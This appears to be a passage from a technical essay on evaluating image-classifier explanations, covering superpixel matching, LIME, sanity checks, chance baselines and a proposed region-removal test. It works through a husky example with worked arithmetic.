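Small changes to real photographs can also make feature similarity a poor guide to image content. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested the part-prototype network ProtoPNet on pictures of birds. They trained two versions built on residual networks and one built on VGG-19.

In the first experiment, they took a prototype of a bird's head that the network had correctly matched to the head in a test picture. They then searched for noise that would lower the similarity at the head and raise it at the stomach. The noise could change each colour value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. In their examples, the prototype then matched the stomach with very high similarity, although people could not see the noise and the network still classified the bird correctly.

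In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression instead of deliberately designed noise. Before training, they saved the pictures of half the bird classes as low-quality JPEG files. They then compared compressed and uncompressed copies of test pictures from those classes. The copies look almost the same to people, but the uncompressed ones were much less similar to the prototypes. The network had apparently learned to use traces of compression as a sign of the class. A patch that seems to match a prototype because it shows a bird's head may therefore match partly because of compression.

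Neither experiment shows how often ordinary photographs cause such errors. The first used noise designed to cause them, and the second used a dataset in which compression was informative. Hoffmann and colleagues do not dispute that prototypes are useful in general, and they found that adversarial training and more varied training pictures made ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate. The JPEG result is probably more relevant to matched regions, because datasets often combine pictures from several sources and a superpixel retains its compression traces.

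### The segmentation decides which regions can win

A search can only return regions that the segmentation produces. If SLIC splits the husky's face between three superpixels, the search cannot return the whole face as one region. *SWAG* (Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues) discusses two remedies. XRAI, an earlier method, uses several overlapping segmentations and widens every superpixel by 5 pixels to include the edges around it. This gives the search more candidate regions, but their boundaries still don't depend on the network.

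SWAG brings the network in through gradients. It scores each pixel by how strongly the class score reacts to it, and gives each superpixel the average score of its pixels. In one version, these scores also help to draw the boundaries, through a third term in SLIC's distance:

D = √( (d_c / w_c)² + (d_s / w_s)² + (d_g / w_g)² )

Here d_c, d_s and d_g are the differences in colour, position and gradient score, and the three w's set their relative weight. Another version drops the colour term.

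To isolate the effect of segmentation, Hartley and colleagues changed only the superpixels in LIME and kept the network, pictures and scoring method the same. They deleted pixels in order of importance and measured the area under the class probability curve, where a lower value means that the probability fell sooner. With VGG16 and 50 superpixels per picture, the area was 0.107 for superpixels based on colour, 0.090 for colour and gradients together, and 0.082 for gradients alone, so the choice of superpixels affected the result. The researchers replaced deleted pixels with zeros, which has the usual problems of filler, but all three versions shared those problems.

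The size of the superpixels matters as well as their shape. With more, smaller superpixels, SWAG did better in the deletion test, but beyond 200 to 300 it became worse at outlining the object, so the best number depends on the purpose.

The number of superpixels to report is another free choice. The husky figure shows three. If the dog covers 30 of 100 superpixels, three drawn at random would include at least one piece of dog 66% of the time, but all three would lie on the dog only 2.5% of the time. Five drawn at random would include at least one piece 84% of the time. Counting any visible piece of dog as a success is therefore a very easy test.

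### Agreement between networks

A highlighted region seems less likely to be an accident of one network if a separately trained network highlights it too. In *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that gradient-based saliency maps agree much better between networks when each superpixel gets the average of its pixels' scores. They measured agreement between pairs of networks for CIFAR-10 (a dataset of small pictures) and ImageNet, using the structural similarity index, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern.

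Some of this gain comes from averaging alone. Let d be the difference between two maps, pixel by pixel. Averaging within groups reduces its squared length by exactly

sum over groups S of |S| · Var(d within S)

where |S| is the number of pixels in the group. The reduction can never be negative, whatever the groups are. Take two maps of four pixels, (4, 0, 1, 3) and (0, 4, 3, 1). They disagree about every pixel, and their squared distance is 40. Average the first two pixels and the last two, and both maps become (2, 2, 2, 2). The agreement is now perfect, but the averages no longer contain any information about which pixel mattered.

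This algebra applies to squared distance, not directly to the structural similarity index. Using the same superpixels for two maps can still raise that index, because the maps then share the same boundaries. But Gong and colleagues found that very large superpixels can reduce both agreement and fidelity, so coarser groups don't automatically improve the index.

They also compared superpixels with squares and random groups, keeping the number of groups the same. The table gives the results for simple gradients on 200 ImageNet pictures. The deletion test removes the most important pixels first, while the insertion test starts with a blank picture and restores those pixels first. Both scores summarise the probability of the class as pixels are removed or restored.

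| Grouping | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 14.0% | 54.2% |
| Superpixels | 13.8% | 62.9% |
| Squares | 21.4% | 58.0% |
| Random groups | 23.0% | 42.9% |

Superpixels beat squares on both tests, so following the outlines in the picture helps a map reflect what affects the class. But these tests measure fidelity, not agreement between networks. Separating the two sources of agreement would require comparing both networks' maps on squares and random groups as well. Any gain in agreement from superpixels beyond the gain from squares would come from their shape.

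The chance level is easier to calculate for a single matched region. If two networks rank 100 superpixels in unrelated ways, the same superpixel comes first in both rankings 1% of the time. With 10 large superpixels, this happens 10% of the time, so agreement on a large region is weaker evidence.

### The best of many candidates

A search returns its highest score, and the highest of many scores is high even when no candidate is related to the target. Suppose the similarity scores for unrelated superpixels follow a bell curve with an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

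| Candidates | Average best score | Score that the best exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

A superpixel's score of 0.66 is less convincing when it is the highest of many. Only about one unrelated superpixel in 215 would score that high, but in a photograph with 100 superpixels, the best would reach 0.66 by chance 37% of the time if their scores were independent. Neighbouring superpixels are often alike, which may lower this chance. Searching over combinations raises it, because 100 superpixels form 161,700 different groups of three.

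The main reply is that two vectors are unlikely to be similar across thousands of features by chance. This is true in the ideal case where vectors point in random directions. In n dimensions, the cosine similarity between two such vectors averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.07 for 200 features and 0.011 for 8,192. With 200 features, the best match among 100 random vectors would reach only about 0.18, so a similarity of 0.6 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

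Real features are never negative after a ReLU, which raises every similarity. If the values before the ReLU are random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero, unrelated vectors have an average similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32. Many features also rise and fall together, so thousands of features may vary in far fewer independent ways. Spiridonov and colleagues allow for this when they measure compression by counting the directions that account for 98% of the variation instead of the number of values. Superpixels with the same grey filler also share the features that the filler produces.

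The reply also doesn't cover the husky figure, where the claim of resemblance is based on the averages of 16 groups of features. If those averages varied independently, the best-matching of 100 unrelated superpixels would typically have a correlation of about 0.6 with the target.

### Baselines for a match

The chance level of similarity depends on the network, the filler and the segmentation, so measuring it is better than assuming a bell curve. Feather and colleagues measured it with their million random pairs. For a matched region, three comparisons would provide most of the evidence. All three would leave the mask's constants out of the target and use the same similarity measure, since different measures can give different best matches.

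The first comparison is with random regions of equal area from the same photograph. Equal area matters because a larger region has less filler around it and more content that could match. If the reported region is the best of 100, each comparison should also take the best of 100 random regions. Comparing the best region with an average one would repeat the mistake in the example above.

The second comparison uses other photographs. One runs the whole search, with the same segmentation settings, on pictures that contain no husky, and records the best score in each. The chance of so good a match is then about

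p = (1 + number of control pictures that score at least as high) / (1 + number of control pictures)

When 9 of 199 control pictures score at least 0.66, p = 10/200 = 0.05. This calculation already accounts for the number of candidates, because every control picture gets a full search. The controls should include snow, forests and other dogs. If snowy pictures without a dog score as high as the husky photograph, the target is not specific to huskies, even if the winning superpixel clearly shows fur.

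The third comparison keeps the photograph and changes the target. If the winning superpixel scores 0.66 for the husky target, 0.64 for the bald eagle and 0.65 for the school bus, it probably wins because it produces strong or typical features of many kinds. Scores of 0.66, 0.35 and 0.30 would show that the match is specific to the husky target. A related class is a harder test than an unrelated one. The white wolf would be a good choice because the network apparently gave it a visible share of the probability for the three superpixels in the husky figure.

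A region that passes all three comparisons matches the target better than chance, but we still can't be certain what content the target represents, because the model metamers also matched far better than chance. We can narrow this down by collecting regions from many photographs that score about as high as the winner and looking for what they share. If some show dark fur and others show shadows on snow, "dark fur" is too narrow a description of the target.

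## Is the matched region what the network used?

A region can keep its features in isolation and beat every baseline, yet have played no part in the prediction. One reason is that the search can target features the network did not have when it made the prediction. Hada and colleagues compared regions of the husky photograph with the masked features, which exist only because the mask changed the network's computation halfway through.

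### A target from an altered network

Suppose a photograph of a dog beside a bus has the features (4, 3, 5, 2), where the first two count in favour of "Siberian husky" and the last two in favour of "school bus". The network classifies the photograph as "school bus". A mask that keeps the first two features, with no constants, gives the target (4, 3, 0, 0) and changes the classification to "Siberian husky". A superpixel of the dog with the features (4, 3, 0, 0) now matches the target perfectly, but it can't explain the original classification. A region that reproduced the original features exactly would score much lower in the search, with a cosine similarity of 0.68.

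The match still provides some information. The mask did not alter the 4 and the 3, so both values were in the network when it classified the photograph. If the comparison includes only the kept features, not the constants, it uses part of the network's original state. A good match then means that the region can produce features that favour "Siberian husky", so the region is a reasonable first guess at where the evidence for a husky lies. The match does not show that those features came from that region in the full photograph, or that they decided the class.

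The constants widen the gap. Hada and colleagues point out in a footnote that the tree would still output the chosen class if the constants replaced the features entirely. Every picture would then have the same feature vector, so there would be no region to find in any of them.

### LIME and a classifier that relied on snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the prediction itself. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), divides the picture into superpixels, greys out random combinations of them and records the network's output f(z) for each altered picture z. A list z′ of ones and zeros records which superpixels stayed visible. LIME then looks for weights w that minimise

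sum over the altered pictures of π(z) · ( f(z) − w·z′ )², where π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

D(x, z) is the distance between the altered picture z and the original x. Pictures closer to the original count for more, and σ sets how quickly their influence falls with distance. At most K weights can be nonzero (Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 for their example photograph). The superpixels with the largest positive weights form the explanation.

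Suppose a picture has two superpixels, a dog and some snow. The probability of "wolf" is 0.8 with both visible, 0.7 with only the snow, 0.1 with only the dog and 0 with neither. Weights of 0.7 for the snow and 0.1 for the dog reproduce all four numbers, so LIME would highlight the snow.

LIME comes much closer to testing what the network used than a search by resemblance does, because every weight depends on what the network did when parts of the picture were missing. But LIME interprets the simple model in place of the network. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) stresses that the weights are meaningful only if the simple model's predictions are close to the network's. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised this and suggested measuring the fit. They also pointed out that no choice of superpixels can explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures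 "retro".

The grey filler is a problem here too. Lindl and colleagues tried eight simple rules for colouring the hidden superpixels in a picture of the class "band-aid", and LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of them. They blame fill colours that resemble the original and superpixels whose outlines reveal their content. Their version of LIME, which uses inpainting, did rank it first. But nobody had established that the network relied on the band-aid, so this is better evidence that their version matches expectations than that it is accurate.

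In the best-known LIME experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues knew what the classifier relied on because they had deliberately biased its training data. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like.

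They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, first without explanations and then with LIME's superpixels. Three judges independently decided whether each answer mentioned the snow or the background.

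| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Some of the change may come from looking at the same pictures twice, since no group did so without explanations. Still, a rise from 12 to 25 is large. The choice of training pictures and the 60 test pictures proved that the classifier used snow. The superpixels let people see this because LIME could highlight the background.

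Cropping Ribeiro and colleagues' pictures to the animal would have removed the snow, which was apparently the basis of every "wolf" answer. The same risk exists in the tree study, where the classes seem to group by background. Hada and colleagues cite the LIME paper as earlier evidence that networks rely on background, and warn that their own network might badly misclassify an object in an unusual setting, such as a bald eagle standing on a road. If they are right, some of the evidence for "Siberian husky" lies outside the dog, and no crop of the dog will reveal it, even if the features match closely. The superpixel search could at least have returned part of the background.

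### Five per cent of the pixels

One way to test a match is to run the region alone and check that the network still predicts the same class. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that pixels can pass this test without showing anything a person would recognise. Their search starts with the full picture and repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss lowers the network's confidence least. The pixels masked last form the sufficient subset.

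On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, an average of less than 5% of the pixels was enough for 99% confidence. Carter and colleagues then kept 5% of the pixels in each test image and set the rest to zero.

| Network | Full pictures | Selected 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | New networks trained and tested on selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% |
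| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% |

Four people who classified 100 of the reduced pictures were right 19.2% of the time, compared with roughly 94% for people who see full CIFAR-10 pictures. On ImageNet, Inception-V3 needed an average of only 9.14% of the picture to reach 90% confidence. The subset of pixels for a pizza followed the shape of the plate and the table behind it, and the subset for a traffic light consisted of sky.

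Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a network finds strong evidence for a class where people see nothing relevant. They argue that the subsets contain real statistical patterns, because new networks learned from them almost as well as from full pictures. The last column of the table supports this, but the new networks may instead have learned to recognise how the selected pixels were arranged. The first network had access to the whole picture when it selected them, so their positions may reveal its answer.

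The subsets are, by construction, sufficient for the network to reach its answer, but it is much less clear that the network relies on them when it is given the whole picture. Carter and colleagues tried two search procedures on CIFAR-10 that favoured different parts of the pictures. They correctly explain that both sets of pixels are sufficient. But if the same network reaches the same answer from different sets of pixels, sufficiency alone cannot identify which set it used.

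The subsets did not work well in other networks either. One ResNet18 classified the pixels selected with it at 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting point reached just 25.8% on the same pixels. Such a subset reflects one network's peculiarities as much as the content of the picture. The husky's superpixels are connected patches, so the search has less freedom to assemble such patterns, but a connected patch can still be background, such as sky.

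### Several sufficient regions in one picture

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) counted how many separate regions of a picture can each support the prediction. They divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and looked for sets of patches that keep at least 90% of a VGG network's original confidence when everything else is black or heavily blurred. A set qualified only if removing any one of its patches would lower the confidence below that threshold. In 80% of the pictures, ten patches (about a fifth of the area) or fewer were enough.

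In the widest search, 79% of pictures had only one sufficient region when no two regions could share a patch, and 18% had between two and four. When two regions could share one patch, at least 31% of pictures had more than one. The paper also gives an average of 1.87 regions without sharing, and two as the most common number, which does not fit with 79% having only one. Separate sufficient regions are therefore common but far from universal. Narrower searches found fewer of them, so an even wider one might find more.

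People understand the network better when they see all of these regions. Shitole and colleagues showed participants two versions of a picture with different parts hidden, and asked which version the network would classify with more confidence. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), single heatmaps made no significant difference, while a diagram of several sufficient regions raised accuracy from an average of 57% to 86%. All the pictures were known to have several explanations, and single heatmaps work worst on such pictures.

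The husky photograph might be such a picture. Suppose one selected feature is produced by max pooling over two responses, 6 from the muzzle and 5 from the snow beside it, and the network outputs "Siberian husky" whenever the feature is at least 4.

| Visible | Feature | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Muzzle and snow | 6 | Siberian husky |
| Muzzle only | 6 | Siberian husky |
| Snow only | 5 | Siberian husky |
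| Neither | 0 | something else |

Either the muzzle or the snow alone is sufficient for the answer, so neither is necessary, and hiding one at a time never changes the class. If we checked only the class, we would wrongly conclude that the network used neither region, when it must have used at least one. The feature's value is more informative because it falls from 6 to 5 without the muzzle but stays at 6 without the snow. In this photograph, the value therefore came from the muzzle, and the snow would contribute only if the muzzle were hidden.

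Matching by resemblance could easily pick the wrong region. The muzzle run alone gives exactly the target value of 6, but if the grey filler raised its response to 8, the snow's response of 5 would be closer to the target and the snow would be selected instead.

LIME does not settle the question. If it gives the four pictures equal importance, its best weights for the feature are 4.33 for the muzzle and 3.33 for the snow. Together they predict 7.67 for the full picture, where the true value is 6, because a sum of separate contributions cannot describe a maximum. The Shapley value, another common approach, averages the effect of adding a region over every order in which the regions could appear. The muzzle adds 6 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, an average of 3.5. The snow adds 5 or 0, an average of 2.5. These averages sum to 6, but the snow gets 2.5 even though removing it from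 this photograph does not change the feature's value.

### Randomised networks

A highlighted region may not depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. The first test replaces the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the top layer and working down, and checks whether the saliency map changes. The second trains the network on pictures with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

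Simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back to the pixels, gave nearly the same map however many layers had random weights, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Both maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores changed almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, because the method multiplies gradients by the image's pixel values. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken that map for a real explanation.

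The first test would be quite easy to run on the husky search. One would give F random weights, compute a new target with the same mask and search again. If the search selected the same superpixels, their colour, size or outline would explain the match better than anything the network had learned.

Passing the weight-randomization test is weaker evidence than failing it. A map that depends on the network's weights can still point to the wrong place, as Grad-CAM does when it highlights pixels the classifier cannot use. *SUNY* (2023), which builds regions from both necessity and sufficiency, reports that its maps change when VGG16's weights are randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) finds the same for its own network and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model uses, which is a stronger conclusion than the test supports.

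Failing a sanity check is not always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the pictures. When pictures were built to contain several objects, only one of which decided the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. In an ordinary photograph, the object often fills the frame, so even a good map may look like an edge detector's output.

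### What attribution scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that score each part of an input and are both complete and linear. In this paper, a "feature" is part of the input, such as a pixel. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a set of baseline inputs, such as a black picture. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each part, every part gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and integrated gradients have both properties.

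A model whose only input is the brightness of a pixel shows the difficulty. The baseline is black. The output is 0.3 at the baseline and 0.8 at a brightness of 0.6, so completeness fixes the score at 0.5. The score would be the same whether the output rises, falls or stays flat as brightness increases around 0.6, because it depends only on the outputs at those two points and not on how the output changes near either of them.

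The theorem generalises this. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether a model's output reacts to small changes in a pixel. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising a model that reacts, and specificity the probability of recognising one that doesn't, both for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the scores can improve on that trade-off.

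The first assumption is that the pixel can take any value in an interval around its current value, and that some baseline values lie outside the range of changes in question. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks generally meet the second assumption, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods are correct for linear models.

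The theorem does not cover gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliable for sufficiently small changes. It also does not cover LIME, occlusion or a search by resemblance, because none of these has to be complete and linear. The theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three image datasets and compared the scores with the effect of changing single pixels. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, but so were gradients and LIME. I would expect superpixels to be an easier test, because a single pixel rarely matters much in a picture, but the experiment did not test them.

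Asking the network directly avoids the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues show that anyone can decide whether an output reacts to a pixel by trying enough random values for it. For a model whose output never changes faster than its input, their formula for detecting a 1% change in the output within a 5% change of the input is

sensitivity = 1 − 0.6ⁿ

with perfect specificity, so n = 5 trials already detect it 92% of the time. The cost rises steeply when several pixels change together. For ten pixels, such as part of a watermark, they estimate roughly 20,000 trials.

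*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if the features carry overlapping information. This is because equally good models can rely on different features, much as the two copies of ResNet18 accepted different pixels. That limits any claim about what husky classifiers use in general, but one can still measure what a particular network uses.

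### Pictures with planted lesions

Another way to check a highlighted region is to add a feature to the image at a known position. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) does this with artificial lesions in brain scans. It compares LIME with its own method, PatternLocal, which also scores superpixels. PatternLocal highlighted fewer superpixels, and they were closer to the lesions than LIME's.

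Both scored worse overall than the other explanation methods in the comparison, although the paper describes many of those methods' maps as noisy and only occasionally aligned with the lesions. This is partly because the superpixels' boundaries do not follow the lesions. If a 200-pixel lesion lies inside a 500-pixel superpixel, even the best choice of superpixel is 60% healthy tissue.

A planted lesion also shows only where the relevant content is. A network might detect the lesion from one edge, and an explanation that highlighted just that edge would get a lower score despite being correct. The wolf classifier was a stronger test in this respect, because Ribeiro and colleagues had checked its behaviour as well as its training pictures.

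### The case for matching as an illustration

A defender of the husky figure can answer that most of this criticism is aimed at a claim nobody made. Hada and colleagues begin by setting aside the question of which part of a picture is responsible for a class, and ask which internal features are. In the title of the passage with the photograph, they call it an illustration. The evidence for their causal claim, that small groups of features control the class, comes from testing the masks in the original network, so the claim would be just as well supported without the crop and the superpixels.

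This is a good defence of the masks. But the passage also describes a general procedure for new pictures, which ends by reporting the "most salient" superpixels. Most readers will take these to be the parts that mattered. The masks' success can't support this reading, because it only establishes a link from features to class, and a match does not test the link from pixels to features.

### Removing the matched region

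A single experiment could test both links by removing the matched region from the whole photograph and measuring, in the network without the mask, how much the total of the kept features and the probability of "Siberian husky" each fall.

The mask has to be off because, with it on, the probability would hardly fall no matter what was missing. If the network originally answered something else, such as "school bus", the experiment can locate evidence for a husky but cannot explain the network's answer.

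The next step is to remove 99 random regions of equal area, using the same filler, and measure the same two falls. For three superpixels, the fairest controls are other groups of three with nearly the same total area, so the holes are similar in number and shape. This comparison is needed because any hole disturbs the features, partly through missingness bias. If only two of the random regions lower the selected features as much as the matched region does, the chance of a random region causing so large a fall is about 3%, by the same formula as for control pictures.

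| Selected features | Husky probability | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fall more than with random regions | Falls more than with random regions | The network used the region for both |
| Fall more than with random regions | Does not | The region fed the features, but other evidence was enough for the class |
| Do not | Falls more than with random regions | The region mattered through features outside the mask |
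| Do not | Does not | The network did not use the region, or another region took its place |

Cases like the muzzle and the snow make the last row ambiguous. Removing the matched region together with each of the other high-scoring regions would help distinguish the two readings. Such failures occurred with Kenny and colleagues' superpixels on ImageNet.

Even in the first row, hiding the region might lower the selected features and separately lower the class probability through other features. To check, one can keep the region hidden but restore the selected features to their original values before they enter g. Suppose hiding the region lowers the husky probability from 0.90 to 0.50, and restoring the selected features raises it to 0.85. This recovers 0.35 of the 0.40 lost, so most of the region's effect passes through the features that the mask selected.

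With 99 random regions, this takes 101 runs of the full network and one extra run of g per photograph. Repeating it on all 200 husky test pictures would take about 20,200 full runs, which is a small job for a network with 64 × 64 pixel inputs.
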